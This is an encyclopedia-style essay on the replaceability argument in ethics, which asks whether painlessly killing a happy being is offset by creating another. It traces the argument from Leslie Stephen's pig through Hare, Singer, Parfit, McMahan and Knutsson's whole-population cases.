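# The Replaceability Argument: Whether Killing Can Be Offset by Creating Another Happy Life

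## Stephen's pig and the form of the argument

Defenders of the replaceability argument in moral philosophy hold that painlessly killing a being with a good life is no loss on balance if another being, with a life at least as good, comes into existence in its place. They call a being *replaceable* when this is true of it. The argument began as a defence of eating meat, and farm animals are still its usual subject. But it does not depend on species, and philosophers now discuss it largely as a problem for utilitarianism, the family of theories on which the right act is whatever produces the most welfare. If only welfare counts, a happy person seems no less replaceable than a happy hen.

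### Three early versions

The passage that later writers quote comes from *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), by the English essayist Leslie Stephen. He was replying to a lecture in which the biologist T. H. Huxley had argued that moral progress means combating the struggle for existence. Stephen answered that the struggle had always included tacit alliances, in which one species depends on another, and that human beings have merely begun to make such alliances on purpose. Livestock were one of his examples. "The pig has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon," he wrote, since a wholly Jewish world would contain no pigs. The pig dies early, but "he makes a good bargain of it", because he gets a good sty, plenty to eat every day, and keepers with the strongest interest in his health. Stephen therefore thought that kindness to animals was the weakest of all arguments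 for vegetarianism. He reprinted the essay in 1896 in *Social Rights and Duties*, the book philosophers usually cite.

Between the two printings, the philosopher D. G. Ritchie used the same thought in *Natural Rights* (1895). He introduced the line about Jews and pigs with the words "it has been well said", presumably with Stephen's essay in mind, and then asked whether a vegetarian world would contain any sheep or cattle, "well cared for, and guarded against starvation". Here the benefit is a decent life, which is more than mere existence. Ritchie denied that animals have rights against human beings, but he allowed that people may have "duties of kindness towards the animals", in a sentence that the vegetarian campaigner Henry Salt quotes in *Have Animals Rights?*. Raising animals well and then slaughtering them is consistent with that position.

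Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, had defended meat a century before on different grounds. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote of eating animals that "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse". He reasoned that animals do not live in dread of the future, and that a death at human hands is usually quicker and less painful than a natural one. He also wrote that animals killed as a nuisance "are never the worse for being dead". But he wanted the law to forbid tormenting animals.

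Bentham claims that an animal loses nothing by dying. If so, there is no loss for a replacement to make up for, whether the animal is an ox or a troublesome rat. Stephen concedes that an early death is a loss to the animal but maintains that something else makes up for it. Delon (2016), in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, counts Bentham as apparently endorsing a version of the replaceability argument. That reading is generous, since Bentham's footnote doesn't mention replacement. Bentham's claim also fits poorly with his own measure of value. An animal that dies in the middle of a pleasant life misses the pleasures it would have had, whether or not it was looking forward to them, and someone who adds up pleasures has to count that loss. Stephen's version has the advantage of admitting it from the start.

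### The premises

Stephen's remark is close to a quip, and it takes some work to turn it into an argument. For a single killing, the argument needs five premises:

1. The animal's life was good, and the rest of it would have been good too.
2. The death is painless and involves no fear.
3. A successor will exist only because of the killing.
4. The successor's life will contain at least as much welfare as the rest of the first animal's life would have contained.
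5. The successor's welfare counts like anyone else's, even though its existence depends on the choice.

If all five hold, the killing leaves total welfare no lower than it would otherwise have been. Someone who cares only about that total then has no objection to the killing, as long as nobody else is worse off. This proviso matters because, as Delon points out, any type of farming also affects the number and welfare of the other animals living on the land, and a full total would have to include them.

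Premise 4 compares the new animal's life with the life the first animal had left. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) names the argument and states the condition that the new animal must lead a life as pleasant as the first would have led had it gone on living. McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, likewise measures the successor's life against the remaining life of the animal that dies. So an old hen with one good month left is easy to replace, while replacing a young hen with years ahead of her takes either one long-lived successor or several short-lived ones.

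Premise 3 rules out counting a new life that would have arrived anyway. Miguel, in *Against Animal Replaceability*, illustrates this with an incident of November 2017, when someone shot dead a lynx that had escaped from an animal park in Wales. Suppose that another lynx at the park had given birth straight afterwards to a cub with just as good a life ahead of it. The birth would not justify the shooting, because it would have happened anyway, and the shooting would still leave one happy lynx instead of two. Miguel concludes that the new life must be a consequence of the killing, and that the person who kills must have had no way of getting the new life while sparing the old one. A farmer with limited space, who depends on selling meat to pay for the next generation, can plausibly meet both conditions.

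Miguel then argues that, strictly speaking, no killing meets these conditions. Killing a hen does not produce another hen, because somebody has to breed, hatch and feed the successor. On the restriction Miguel proposes, the results of a whole sequence of acts are not results of any one act within it, so the successor's life cannot count in favour of the killing. The natural reply is to judge the sequence as a whole, and Miguel does not claim that the restriction blocks every utilitarian theory that does so. But he objects that a single impermissible act might taint a sequence with good results, and he reasonably asks for a systematic account of how the two are related, which he says nobody has yet given. Still, a farmer deciding whether to set up a system of slaughter and restocking is choosing the whole sequence, so the restriction does little to protect the hens in that decision.

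### Whether the pig gains or the world does

Delon distinguishes two claims people may be making when they say that a good life offsets an early death. The first is that the animal itself gains overall, because a short happy life is better for it than no life at all. The second is that the world gains, because the extra happiness outweighs the harm of death, even if death harms the animal more than existence benefited it. Defending the first claim requires showing that death does not harm the animal much, while defending the second requires showing that a benefit "for the world" can override a harm to an individual.

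Stephen makes both claims. The pig's good bargain is a gain to the pig. A few lines later, he says that exterminating wolves makes room for more sheep, and he expects the result to be more life on the planet and therefore "a decided gain on the balance", at least in the opinion of people who are not pessimists. This second gain is in the total, not to the wolves.

Stephen's argument about the pig does not require a later pig. The pig is alive because people planned to eat it, and the bargain is complete when it dies. Singer reads a later pig into the passage, so that the benefit meat eaters confer on the next animal compensates for the loss they inflict on this one. Salt had already read Stephen this way in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), which rejects the reasoning as a fallacy. In it, the philosopher congratulates himself on having benefited a pig by eating its predecessor. The five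 premises above formalize this later-pig version, in which the world's total welfare stays the same.

There is a good reason to prefer it. A pig with ten good years ahead of it on the morning of its slaughter has done well compared with a pig that never existed. But never existing is no longer an option, and being killed is much worse for the pig than being spared. Delon remarks that happy animals, if they could weigh such things, would prefer life to death, and that learning they owed their existence to the plan to kill them would not change their minds. The bargain is therefore a better argument for breeding the pig than for killing it. The next pig still has something at stake on the morning of the slaughter, since it will exist only if this one dies.

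Some modern defenders of meat appeal to a third kind of gain. The food writer Michael Pollan, whom both Delon and Singer discuss, argues that chickens depend on their human predators for their well-being, though perhaps only as a species and not as individuals. This defense makes two assumptions that the replaceability argument does not. It assumes that a species has value beyond the welfare of its members and, as Delon notes, that the breed could not survive in small numbers in the wild or in sanctuaries.

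### Whose welfare counts, and what welfare is

Utilitarians disagree about premise 5. On the *total view*, people should maximize the sum of welfare, whether by improving lives or by adding happy ones. On the *prior existence view*, only the welfare of beings who already exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, counts in a decision. Singer stresses that this includes some beings who are not yet alive. A calf due next spring counts in today's decisions if it will be born whatever the farmer decides today.

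Defenders of the total view accept premise 5, but defenders of the prior existence view must reject it because of premise 3. Under premise 3, the successor must exist because of the killing; otherwise, like the lynx cub, it could not justify the killing. But on the prior existence view, the welfare of a being that would exist only because of the killing has no weight in deciding whether to kill.

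Utilitarians also disagree about what to add up. *Hedonistic utilitarians* hold that the right act yields the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, while *preference utilitarians* hold that it best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. The difference matters greatly for killing. Death deprives any happy creature of future pleasures, which a hedonistic utilitarian counts as a loss. A preference utilitarian instead counts the desires that death thwarts, and a painless death thwarts none if the creature wants nothing beyond the present moment.

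This is why *person* in this debate means a being aware of itself as existing over time, whatever its species. Singer calls a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure or pain, *merely conscious* if it lacks this awareness. Delon gives great apes and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as examples of animals that may be persons, and foetuses as examples of humans that are not. McMahan's definition also requires some degree of rationality and autonomy. When he wrote *Practical Ethics*, Singer accepted that the argument applies to merely conscious beings but exempted persons, who can want to go on living.

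### A shed of hens

Suppose a shed has room for 100 hens, and each hen enjoys one unit of welfare a year. The farmer painlessly kills each hen when she is two years old and immediately replaces her with a young one. Over ten years, 500 hens live in the shed, each with two units of welfare, for a total of 1,000. If the farmer instead killed none of them and the first 100 hens lived contentedly for all ten years, each would have ten units, and the total would again be 1,000.

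Small changes to the assumptions make the totals unequal. If each place is empty for a month between hens, the shed loses about 33 units over the decade. If each of the 500 deaths involves a tenth of a unit of distress, it loses another 50. Other assumptions favour killing. If hens enjoy only half a unit a year after their fifth birthday, those that live out the decade would have seven and a half units each, or 750 for the shed, against 1,000 with regular slaughter. Someone who must always maximize the total would then have to kill the hens. Delon attributes this stronger conclusion to R. M. Hare, Singer's teacher at Oxford, for whom replacing animals is required, and not merely allowed, whenever it gives the best result.

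A two-year-old hen in the original shed has eight good years left. If the farmer kills her, a single young hen will take her place and live out those eight years.

A hedonistic utilitarian who holds the total view subtracts eight units for the first hen, adds eight for the second, and finds no loss. One who holds the prior existence view also subtracts eight but adds nothing, because the second hen will exist only if the first one dies, so the killing is a loss of eight units. It could still be right if it gave people who already exist more than eight units of pleasure, though a few meals are unlikely to give that much. Once the second hen has hatched, she counts too, so killing her later would be another loss.

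For a preference utilitarian, whether killing a hen is wrong depends on what she wants. If she is merely conscious, a painless death thwarts none of her desires, so this theory alone gives no objection to killing her, even if nobody replaces her. McMahan calls that highly implausible. Singer avoids it by holding that pleasant experience has value whether or not anyone wants it, and a replacement can then make up for the lost value. If the hen does want to go on living, her death thwarts a desire. A preference utilitarian who holds the prior existence view counts this against the killing and gives the successor no weight. On the total view, the answer depends on whether a new hen's satisfied desires can make up for the old hen's thwarted one, and preference utilitarians disagree about that.

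### What the argument cannot defend

Even if this reasoning is sound, it applies to much less killing than people carry out. Singer observes that animals in factory farms are so crowded and confined that their lives seem to be more of a burden to them than a benefit. In a shed where each hen's year is worth minus one unit, ten years of prompt replacement add up to minus 1,000, and every new bird lowers the total. Pollan and the British food writer Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall, who have both revived Stephen's argument, condemn factory farming outright. The example also leaves out male chicks, which Delon notes are of no use to the egg industry. A chick that dies soon after hatching has had no good life to set against its death.

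The argument also does not extend to animals that nobody replaces. Delon excludes wild-caught fish and game that breeds without human help, because they do not owe their existence to the people who kill them. The argument also does not cover the last flock of hens on a farm that is closing down, even if their lives were as good as those of earlier flocks, because the farmer will not replace them.

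## The view that every sentient being is replaceable

R. M. Hare accepted the replaceability argument more fully than his student Singer did. Hare was a total utilitarian who measured welfare by the satisfaction of preferences, and he thought the total should include the preferences of beings who will exist only if somebody creates them. He applied this theory to eating meat in his essay *Why I Am Only a Demi-Vegetarian* (1993). Hare's demi-vegetarian eats little meat and is careful about which kinds.

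### Hare and the farmed trout

Hare's case for counting possible beings starts from how people feel about their own lives. In a passage that Delon quotes, he wrote that "happy existing people are certainly glad they exist", and he inferred that they must be comparing their existence with possible non-existence. He then applied the comparison to fish, saying he would prefer the whole life of a trout on a small farm in the English countryside both to the life of almost any wild fish and to not existing.

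Hare thought existence matters because nobody can receive any benefit without it, not because it is a benefit in itself. He therefore judged whether farmers wrong their animals by weighing the benefits and harms of the entire process, from breeding to slaughter. He concluded that if the animals are happy while they live, the process does them more good than harm, since a short happy life is better for an animal than none. Whether killing is permissible then depends on how many animals of each species, including our own, people ought to bring into existence. Hare proposed to settle that by counting quality-adjusted years of life. Delon (2020), in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, reports that Hare considered organic animal farming permissible, and perhaps required on land where crops will not grow.

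Henry Salt called it nonsense to compare existing with never existing, because a being that does not exist can be neither happy nor unhappy. Hare can agree that no trout suffers by never hatching. But he makes the comparison as someone who already exists, and Salt accepted that an existing person may feel that he would rather have lived than not. It is harder to say whether being glad to exist gives anyone a reason to create others who would be glad.

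In *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (1975), Hare reasoned that because he enjoyed his life, he was glad that his parents had not aborted him. He concluded that, other things being equal, people should not abort a fetus that will probably become a person who enjoys being alive. This argument treats fetuses as replaceable. As Singer explains it, the objection to an abortion no longer applies if the parents will later have another child whom they would not otherwise have had.

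Singer replies that imagining ourselves in the place of an existing being is very different from imagining ourselves in the place of one who might never exist. We have a reason to satisfy an existing being's preferences. A merely possible person has no preferences yet, and we aren't obliged to create that person just because they could satisfy most of the preferences they would have. If Singer is right, Hare's gladness shows that a happy life is worth having, but not that anyone has a duty to start one.

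### Two women and a warming planet

Singer nevertheless came to believe that the welfare of merely possible people matters. According to Delon, he agreed with Salt in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975) but changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*. He was influenced by the work of Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who studied choices that determine which people will exist.

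Parfit imagined two women. The first is three months pregnant, and her doctor tells her that the fetus has a defect that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still worth living. She can cure it by taking a pill with no side effects. The second woman has not yet conceived. She has a temporary, untreatable condition that will give any child she conceives in the next three months the same defect. If she waits three months to conceive, her child will not have it. If the first woman does not take the pill and the second does not wait, Parfit and Singer think both act wrongly, and equally wrongly if waiting would have been no harder than taking a pill.

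The first woman's child can complain that she would have had a better life if her mother had taken the pill, but the second woman's child cannot, because if her mother had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. The second child's life is worth living, so her mother has not harmed her. On the prior existence view, it is hard to see what the second woman did wrong. Singer argues that we can explain the wrong only by giving weight to the better life that a child who never existed would have had. The farmer's defence also requires giving weight to the life of a being that might never exist, because the next hen will exist only if the farmer kills this one.

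Since some people are unsure about the case of the two women, Singer adds a second case about climate policy, adapted from one of Parfit's. Under Business As Usual, rich countries keep using the cheapest energy available. The present generation, its children and perhaps its grandchildren live well, but sometime in the next century conditions become much worse and stay that way for several centuries, though life remains worth living. Under Sustainability, people quickly stop using fossil fuels. The next few generations are slightly worse off, but later generations are much better off for many centuries.

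The choice of policy also affects who will exist. People who travel less and work in different industries meet different partners and have different children, so after a few generations the two policies lead to entirely different populations. Singer imagines leaving the people of the twenty-third century a document explaining that they have no grounds for complaint, because under Sustainability they would never have lived. Most people would still think it wrong to choose Business As Usual. Yet the prior existence view seems to recommend it, since it is better for everyone who exists now or will exist whichever policy is chosen.

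The prior existence view also has trouble explaining why it is wrong to create a child whose life will be wretched. But the two women and the climate case are a problem for it even when every life is worth living. In both cases, the choice seems wrong because the people who come to exist are worse off than the people who could have existed instead. Anyone who thinks this matters has to count the welfare of people whose existence depends on the choice.

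### The same-number objection

McMahan agrees that such cases challenge the prior existence view, but he denies that they support replaceability. They are what Parfit called Same Number Choices, in which the same number of people exist whatever the agent does. The second woman will have one child either way. Replacement is a Different Number Choice because it changes how many individuals ever live. If a farmer kills a hen and hatches a successor instead of sparing her, two hens will have lived rather than one, even though the shed never holds both at once.

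McMahan compares two pairs of options. In the first, one could save a 60-year-old, who will then live to 80, or ensure that the next person born is someone who will live to 80 rather than a different person who will live to 60. Each option adds 20 years of life, and Parfit thought the reasons for them were equally strong. In the second, one could save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create an additional person who will live to 60. Each option adds 60 years. If the years are equally good, the total view implies that the reasons are again equally strong. McMahan finds this difficult to believe, and he notes that Parfit never claimed it.

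His judgment about the 20-year-old is hard to reject. Most people would save a 20-year-old even if he or she had no family or friends, so a total utilitarian cannot explain the judgment only by the grief a young adult's death causes. The judgment is also compatible with a principle between the two utilitarian views. One could hold that if the same number of people will exist either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, without holding that extra happy people make the world better. This principle would explain what the second woman did wrong, and it would not excuse a farmer for killing a hen.

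The climate case is slightly more complicated, because policies that change who has children with whom will almost certainly also change how many children are born. This does little to support the total view. Business As Usual looks wrong because people live badly under it for centuries, and it would look just as wrong if the two populations were the same size.

Defenders of the total view can still say that it handles all of these choices with a single rule. Singer thinks its critics have found many faults in it but have not solved the problems to which it gives "a consistent, if uncongenial, answer". Consistency is probably the best argument for the view, though a consistent rule can still give the wrong answer about the 20-year-old.

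McMahan objects to Singer's evidence but does not reject every form of replaceability. He believes there is a moral reason to create a well-off individual where there would otherwise be none, but that it is weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to an individual who already has an interest in it. The total view requires the two reasons to be equally strong, so that a good year in a new life makes up for a good year lost from an existing one. That equality is easier to accept for hens than for people. Someone who is sure that we should save the 20-year-old may be much less sure whether to save a two-year-old hen with eight good years ahead of her or to hatch a new hen who will live for eight years.

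### Sentient beings as receptacles

Singer writes that defenders of the total view must regard sentient beings as valuable only because they make valuable experiences possible, as if each being were a receptacle for something precious. On this view, no harm is done if a receptacle breaks, as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling.

He immediately cautions readers not to take this too seriously. Unlike a precious liquid, which can exist outside any particular bottle, pleasure cannot exist apart from a being who feels it, so even on the total view sentient beings are not merely receptacles. This is true, but it does little to protect any one of them. The pleasure in the shed requires some conscious hen, and the new hen meets that requirement as well as the old one did.

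The metaphor is also misleading because nothing passes from the old hen to the new one. Defenders of the total view can admit this, since they claim only that the replacement leaves the world as a whole no worse. When critics such as the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan object to treating animals as receptacles, they are attacking the idea that it doesn't matter who has the pleasure.

### From hens to people

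This reasoning applies to people as well as hens. Suppose a woman of 40 has 40 good years ahead of her, each worth one unit of welfare. Somebody kills her painlessly, and because of this a child comes to exist who will live for 80 equally good years. On the total view, killing her removes 40 units of welfare and creating the child adds 80. On these figures, a newborn with ordinary prospects would more than replace almost any adult, because adults have already lived part of their lives.

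Grief, fear and the cost of bringing up a child would reduce the gain in practice. Delon writes that under hedonistic utilitarianism persons are replaceable too, though less easily than other sentient beings, because their lives are richer and killing them has many side effects. Singer denies that the replaceability of persons also follows if welfare consists in satisfied preferences.

Singer observes that if it is good to create happy lives, then presumably it is good to have as many happy beings on the planet as it can hold. The planet could sustain far more small animals than people, so the replaceability argument seems to imply that we should eliminate almost all human beings and replace them with happy mice. A meat eater who uses the argument therefore needs a reason to prefer happy people to happy mice. Singer points out that any such reason would also count against raising animals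 for meat, because the earth can support more people if they grow plants to eat, except in some areas suitable only for pasture.

### Replacing everyone

In *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, Jamieson (1984) described a version of the argument that covers the whole human population. He called it the Replacement Argument. It is supposed to show that a utilitarian cannot object to somebody painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place. Jamieson wrote that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because it seemed vulnerable to this argument and to the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Although the Repugnant Conclusion became one of the best-known problems in ethics, Knutsson (2019)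 found that academic writers had barely mentioned the Replacement Argument since Jamieson's paper.

Knutsson rewords and names two similar cases that others had raised. In Suboptimal Earth, an agent can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings, which might be genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future sum of well-being would be greater, possibly only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world has become a paradise with no suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. The killer in this second case could not claim to be relieving anyone's misery.

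Knutsson tests what he calls traditional utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no other available act would lead to a greater sum of well-being. In Jamieson's case, the replacements are exactly as happy as the people they replace, so killing everyone and leaving them alone are both right if the agent has no better option. In Knutsson's case, the replacements have slightly more total well-being, so if those are the only two options, killing everyone is right and sparing them is wrong.

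The two options must be the only ones, or at least the best. Knutsson allows the new beings to come into existence somewhere other than Earth. If they could flourish there while humans carried on here, the total would be greater still and the killing would be wrong. His cases, like that of the farmer's shed, therefore apply only if the existing population takes up space or resources that the new one needs, or otherwise gets in its way.

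Knutsson uses these cases to defend negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimize suffering, against a common objection. He does not use them to show that traditional utilitarianism is false. Since the 1950s, critics have argued that a negative utilitarian who could kill everyone painlessly ought to do it, because the dead do not suffer. Many of these critics favour traditional utilitarianism, but Knutsson argues that they cannot reject negative utilitarianism on this ground and then adopt a theory that also implies we should kill everyone in some circumstances.

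Knutsson goes further and finds the traditional utilitarian's killings more objectionable than the negative utilitarian's. People are most willing to accept killing when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack the public. Creating additional happiness does not seem to justify anything so serious. This is plausible when the choice is between preventing agony and adding pleasure, but much less so when Knutsson applies it to another case, a paradise whose inhabitants may suffer only mildly and briefly. A negative utilitarian would have to kill them all, which is not much like a police officer stopping an attack. Knutsson also holds that positive well-being does not exist, which few traditional utilitarians would accept. But he needs only the more modest claim that both theories face the same kind of objection,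 and his cases establish that.

### How utilitarians reply

Hare replied to such cases by separating what makes an act right from how people should make decisions. He imagined an "archangel" who always knows which option will produce the most welfare, and a "prole" who can only follow simple rules. Real people are somewhere in between. Since they are short of time and information and reason badly under pressure, Hare thought they would do more good by following firm rules in everyday life, including strong rules against harming persons. In his view, they should think like the archangel when they choose those rules and in exceptional situations that the rules weren't designed for.

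Knutsson replies that this does not change which acts are right. If killing and replacing everyone would maximize well-being, it is still right on Hare's theory, even if a well-brought-up person would never do it. Knutsson also argues that firm rules would not be best for everybody, because a dictator or corporate leader who might one day have the power to replace humanity could do more good by being prepared to use it. And if exceptional situations call for calculation, a choice about the entire future is surely one of them.

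Delon raises a different worry, that Hare's position on farm animals is psychologically unstable. Hare wanted people to treat these animals with respect even though they were replaceable under his deeper theory. Delon argues that people who are allowed to treat animals as interchangeable sources of food will come to see them that way. Human beings are safer from this because Hare's everyday rules forbid farming them.

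Other utilitarians say that killing everyone would never maximize well-being in practice. Knutsson thinks this defence works no better for traditional utilitarians than for negative ones. Both have good reasons to cooperate with people who do not share their values, and both would find killing everyone extremely hard. He considers artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches humans across a wide range of tasks) one of the most feasible ways to cause human extinction. Such a system might spread through space and create vast numbers of sentient beings, which could greatly increase suffering. A negative utilitarian would therefore have a strong reason not to use it, while a traditional utilitarian might welcome the new beings if they were happy. But an attempt could go wrong and prevent an enormous amount of well-being, and Knutsson thinks a careful and peaceful approach is plausibly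 best for traditional utilitarians.

Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, richard_ngo (2019) put Suboptimal Earth to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. One contributor answered that utilitarians would inevitably accept it and that judgments about particular cases are a poor way to test a moral theory, since many of them are just products of evolution. The contributor argued for accepting it from two main premises, that only subjective experience matters and that personal identity does not. To support the second, the contributor asked what would be bad about vaporizing someone in their sleep if a perfect clone appeared a millisecond later.

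That example is less useful than it looks, because a perfect clone would have the sleeper's memories, friendships and unfinished plans. Almost everything the sleeper cared about would continue the next morning. The new beings in Suboptimal Earth would have none of this. So a person can be indifferent to a clone replacing the sleeper and still object to strangers replacing everyone.

Carl Shulman, who is sympathetic to consequentialism but does not call himself a utilitarian, rejected the replacement in the same thread. He argued that utilitarians would do better to commit in advance to cooperating with people who hold other moral views. The universe contains billions of galaxies, and he thought it would be absurdly single-minded not to leave even one to the beings who already exist. Knutsson asked about a totalitarian leader so powerful that nobody else's cooperation matters. Shulman doubted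 that even this would remove every practical reason for restraint. But he said he would reject the killing even without such reasons, because he also gives weight to moral views that are not utilitarian, which a strict total utilitarian cannot do.

Another contributor complained that the thought experiment conflates two questions: whether Suboptimal Earth would be better than the present world, and whether anyone should kill to bring it about. A utilitarian deciding whether to act must consider how likely the plan is to work. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who proposes such a plan, but it no longer applies if we suppose that the plan is certain to succeed.

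Knutsson wrote in the thread that he could not think of any traditional utilitarian who had discussed the version in which somebody kills and replaces everyone. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö had come close by hoping that wiser and happier beings would one day take our place, but Knutsson knew of no place where Tännsjö had endorsed killing people to make room for them.

Singer went further in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023). The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, raised a case he credited to the philosopher Bernard Williams. In it, aliens are coming to Earth who may do away with us and could be happier here than we are. Singer replied "Okay, you've just met one" when Cowen said he didn't think he knew any utilitarians who would fight on the aliens' side.

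At first, Singer said he would side with the aliens only if they were wiser than us, gave full weight to human interests, and had correctly calculated that a better world required our disappearance. Cowen objected that this made them nicer than he had intended, since he had supposed only that they were happier, with less stress and depression. Singer said he would still take their side. If their victory would produce more happiness overall, their interests coincided with the general good, and he claimed no particular loyalty to his own species over that. When Cowen asked what he would do if there were no common measure of human and alien happiness, Singer said he would not know. He still refused to back the humans by default, because "this is not about a football team".

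Singer's answer shows how little weight he gives to species membership, but he does not quite endorse replaceability. Cowen's aliens already exist, so even a defender of the prior existence view would count their happiness, and could side with them if they stood to gain more than humans would lose. Siding with the happier beings requires the total view only if they do not exist yet. By the time of the interview, Singer had given up preference utilitarianism for hedonistic utilitarianism, which, combined with the total view, makes persons replaceable. But McMahan considers Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek's discussion of the problem in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) brief and inconclusive.

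## Singer's view that self-consciousness makes a being irreplaceable

For more than thirty years, Singer argued that self-consciousness marks the boundary between replaceable and irreplaceable beings, whereas Hare's theory draws no boundary between hens and people. Singer held that creating somebody else does not make up for thwarting a person's desire to go on living, a desire that merely conscious beings cannot have. He kept this boundary through three editions of *Practical Ethics*, although he justified it differently in each, and in 2014 he adopted a theory that does not support it.

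### Two rules for two kinds of being

Allegri (2025) explains in *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics* that Singer was in effect taking the prior existence view when he sided with Salt in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975). On that view, a hen is no more replaceable than a person.

By the time he published *Practical Ethics* in 1979, Singer had begun to doubt that view. He asked why the pain a possible child would feel is a reason not to conceive it, if the pleasure it would feel is no reason to conceive it. The total view treats the two alike, but it seemed to oblige people to have as many happy children as they could, and to make existing people replaceable. As a compromise, Singer tentatively proposed applying the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior existence view to persons. A farmer who killed a hen could then offset the loss by raising another happy hen, but a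 future person's happiness could not justify killing an existing person.

Singer explained the reasoning behind this compromise in *Killing humans and killing animals* (1979). He argued that a being's capacity to see itself as a distinct entity with a future affects how wrong it is to kill that being. This consideration applies only to persons. He added that a happy life is also good in itself, which matters for any being that can be happy.

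The compromise has the implications Singer wanted for killing, but it has strange implications for creating new beings. If an island had room for either a thousand more happy mice or one more happy family, the pleasure of the mice would count in favour of creating them, but the happiness of the family would not count in favour of creating it, because its members would be persons who exist only if somebody chooses to create them. The compromise also doesn't explain what Parfit's second woman does wrong, since her child will grow into a person too. Nor does it answer Singer's own question about the wretched child when the child lives long enough to become self-conscious.

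Singer dropped the proposal in the second edition (1993). *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (Persson, 1995) quotes the new preface, which lists this as one of two significant changes in Singer's underlying views. Singer now thought that preference utilitarianism distinguished persons from merely conscious beings sharply enough for "one version of utilitarianism" to cover both. Allegri identifies that version as the total view, which Singer considered better suited to questions about future generations.

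This made the protection of persons harder to defend. In 1979, Singer gave no weight to a future person's happiness, so it could not justify a killing. From 1993 he counted it, and therefore needed to show that the desires of existing persons give them a protection that hens lack.

### Death and dreamless sleep

Singer's argument begins with merely conscious beings, whose minds contain nothing that links one period of consciousness to the next. Such a being falls asleep with no expectations for the following day and wakes with no awareness of having existed before.

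Suppose somebody kills a group of these animals while they are unconscious and replaces them with the same number of new ones, which will exist only because the first group died. Singer argues that from the perspective of the animals' own awareness, this is no different from the first group losing and regaining consciousness. For a merely conscious being, death is just the end of experiences, as birth is their beginning. Death cannot go against an interest in continuing to live, any more than birth can satisfy an interest in starting to. To that extent, Singer writes, "birth and death cancel each other out".

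A sleeping person is not thinking about the future either. But she went to bed with desires for her future, such as to complete her studies, have children or go on living. If she dies in her sleep, those desires are thwarted even though she never finds out.

Singer supports this with Hare's test of imagining oneself in the position of each being that an action affects. He imagines being a self-conscious being and then a merely conscious one. Only as the self-conscious being would he have desires that extend beyond a period of sleep. So only then would he lose more by dying than by temporarily losing consciousness, and only then would a new being with similar prospects of pleasure fail to make up for the loss.

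The comparison with sleep does not explain why replacement matters. The animals would also not notice if somebody killed them without replacing them, so their lack of awareness cannot be what makes replacement acceptable and killing without replacement bad. A replacement is needed only because Singer also counts the lost pleasure, whether or not the animals wanted it.

In an online discussion of Singer's chapter in March 2011, David Sztybel objected that sleep deprives an animal of a few hours of experience, whereas death deprives it of every good experience it would have had. He added that we give dogs anaesthetics before surgery because it is in their interest, although they don't understand what an anaesthetic is for. Singer replied that an animal in pain wants the pain to stop now, which is reason enough for the anaesthetic. He doubted that beings without desires about the future have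 an interest in continued life. He thought that if they do have one in some sense, then a possible being that would enjoy its life has, in the same sense, an interest in coming into existence.

Singer's argument depends on that last claim, which treats tomorrow's experiences as no more closely connected to the sleeping hen than to the hen that might replace her. A thought experiment by Bernard Williams, which McMahan discusses, gives a reason to doubt this. In it, you learn that over the next hour you will lose every belief, memory, desire and character trait you have, while your brain remains conscious, and that your body will then be horribly tortured. McMahan thinks it would clearly be rational to fear the torture, even though all that would be left of your present psychology by then is the same continuing mind.

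If McMahan is right, having the same mind tomorrow is enough to give a being some interest in tomorrow. The sleeping hen therefore has an interest that her unhatched successor lacks. McMahan considers this interest very weak, so he can still accept replacement in some cases. But it means that creating a new being does not fully make up for killing an existing one, even one that never thinks about its future.

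In the same discussion, Lori Gruen questioned whether farm animals are merely conscious. She argued that a cow that sets off for a greener part of the pasture has an interest in getting there, and therefore in living long enough to arrive. Singer largely accepted this, and said that since the second edition he had come to recognize that the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees. On this view, painlessly killing an animal like Gruen's cow is wrong, but less so than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future.

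This is more believable than a sharp line, but it complicates the idea of replaceability. A new calf might make up for the pleasure the cow loses but not for the short-range desires that her death thwarts. Many animals would then be partly replaceable, and less so the further ahead they look.

### A journey cut short

In the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer also compared the life of a self-conscious being to a long and difficult journey, borrowing Shakespeare's phrase "life's uncertain voyage". He meant the comparison to show why a person's death is a special kind of loss. Travellers put hope, time and effort into reaching their destinations, and the more they have put in, the worse it is to be stopped before they arrive.

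Singer uses the example of a trek to a monastery at the foot of Mount Everest. If Nepal bans tourism while he is only considering the trip, he will be slightly disappointed. The ban will be much worse for him if he has already arranged time off work and bought a non-refundable ticket, and worse still if he has walked most of the way. He compares deciding not to have a child to preventing a journey from starting, when the traveller has made no plans and set no goals. In his view, killing becomes more seriously wrong as a person sets goals and works towards them. Near the end of life, when most of what the person might have achieved is either done or no longer possible, death may again be less of a tragedy.

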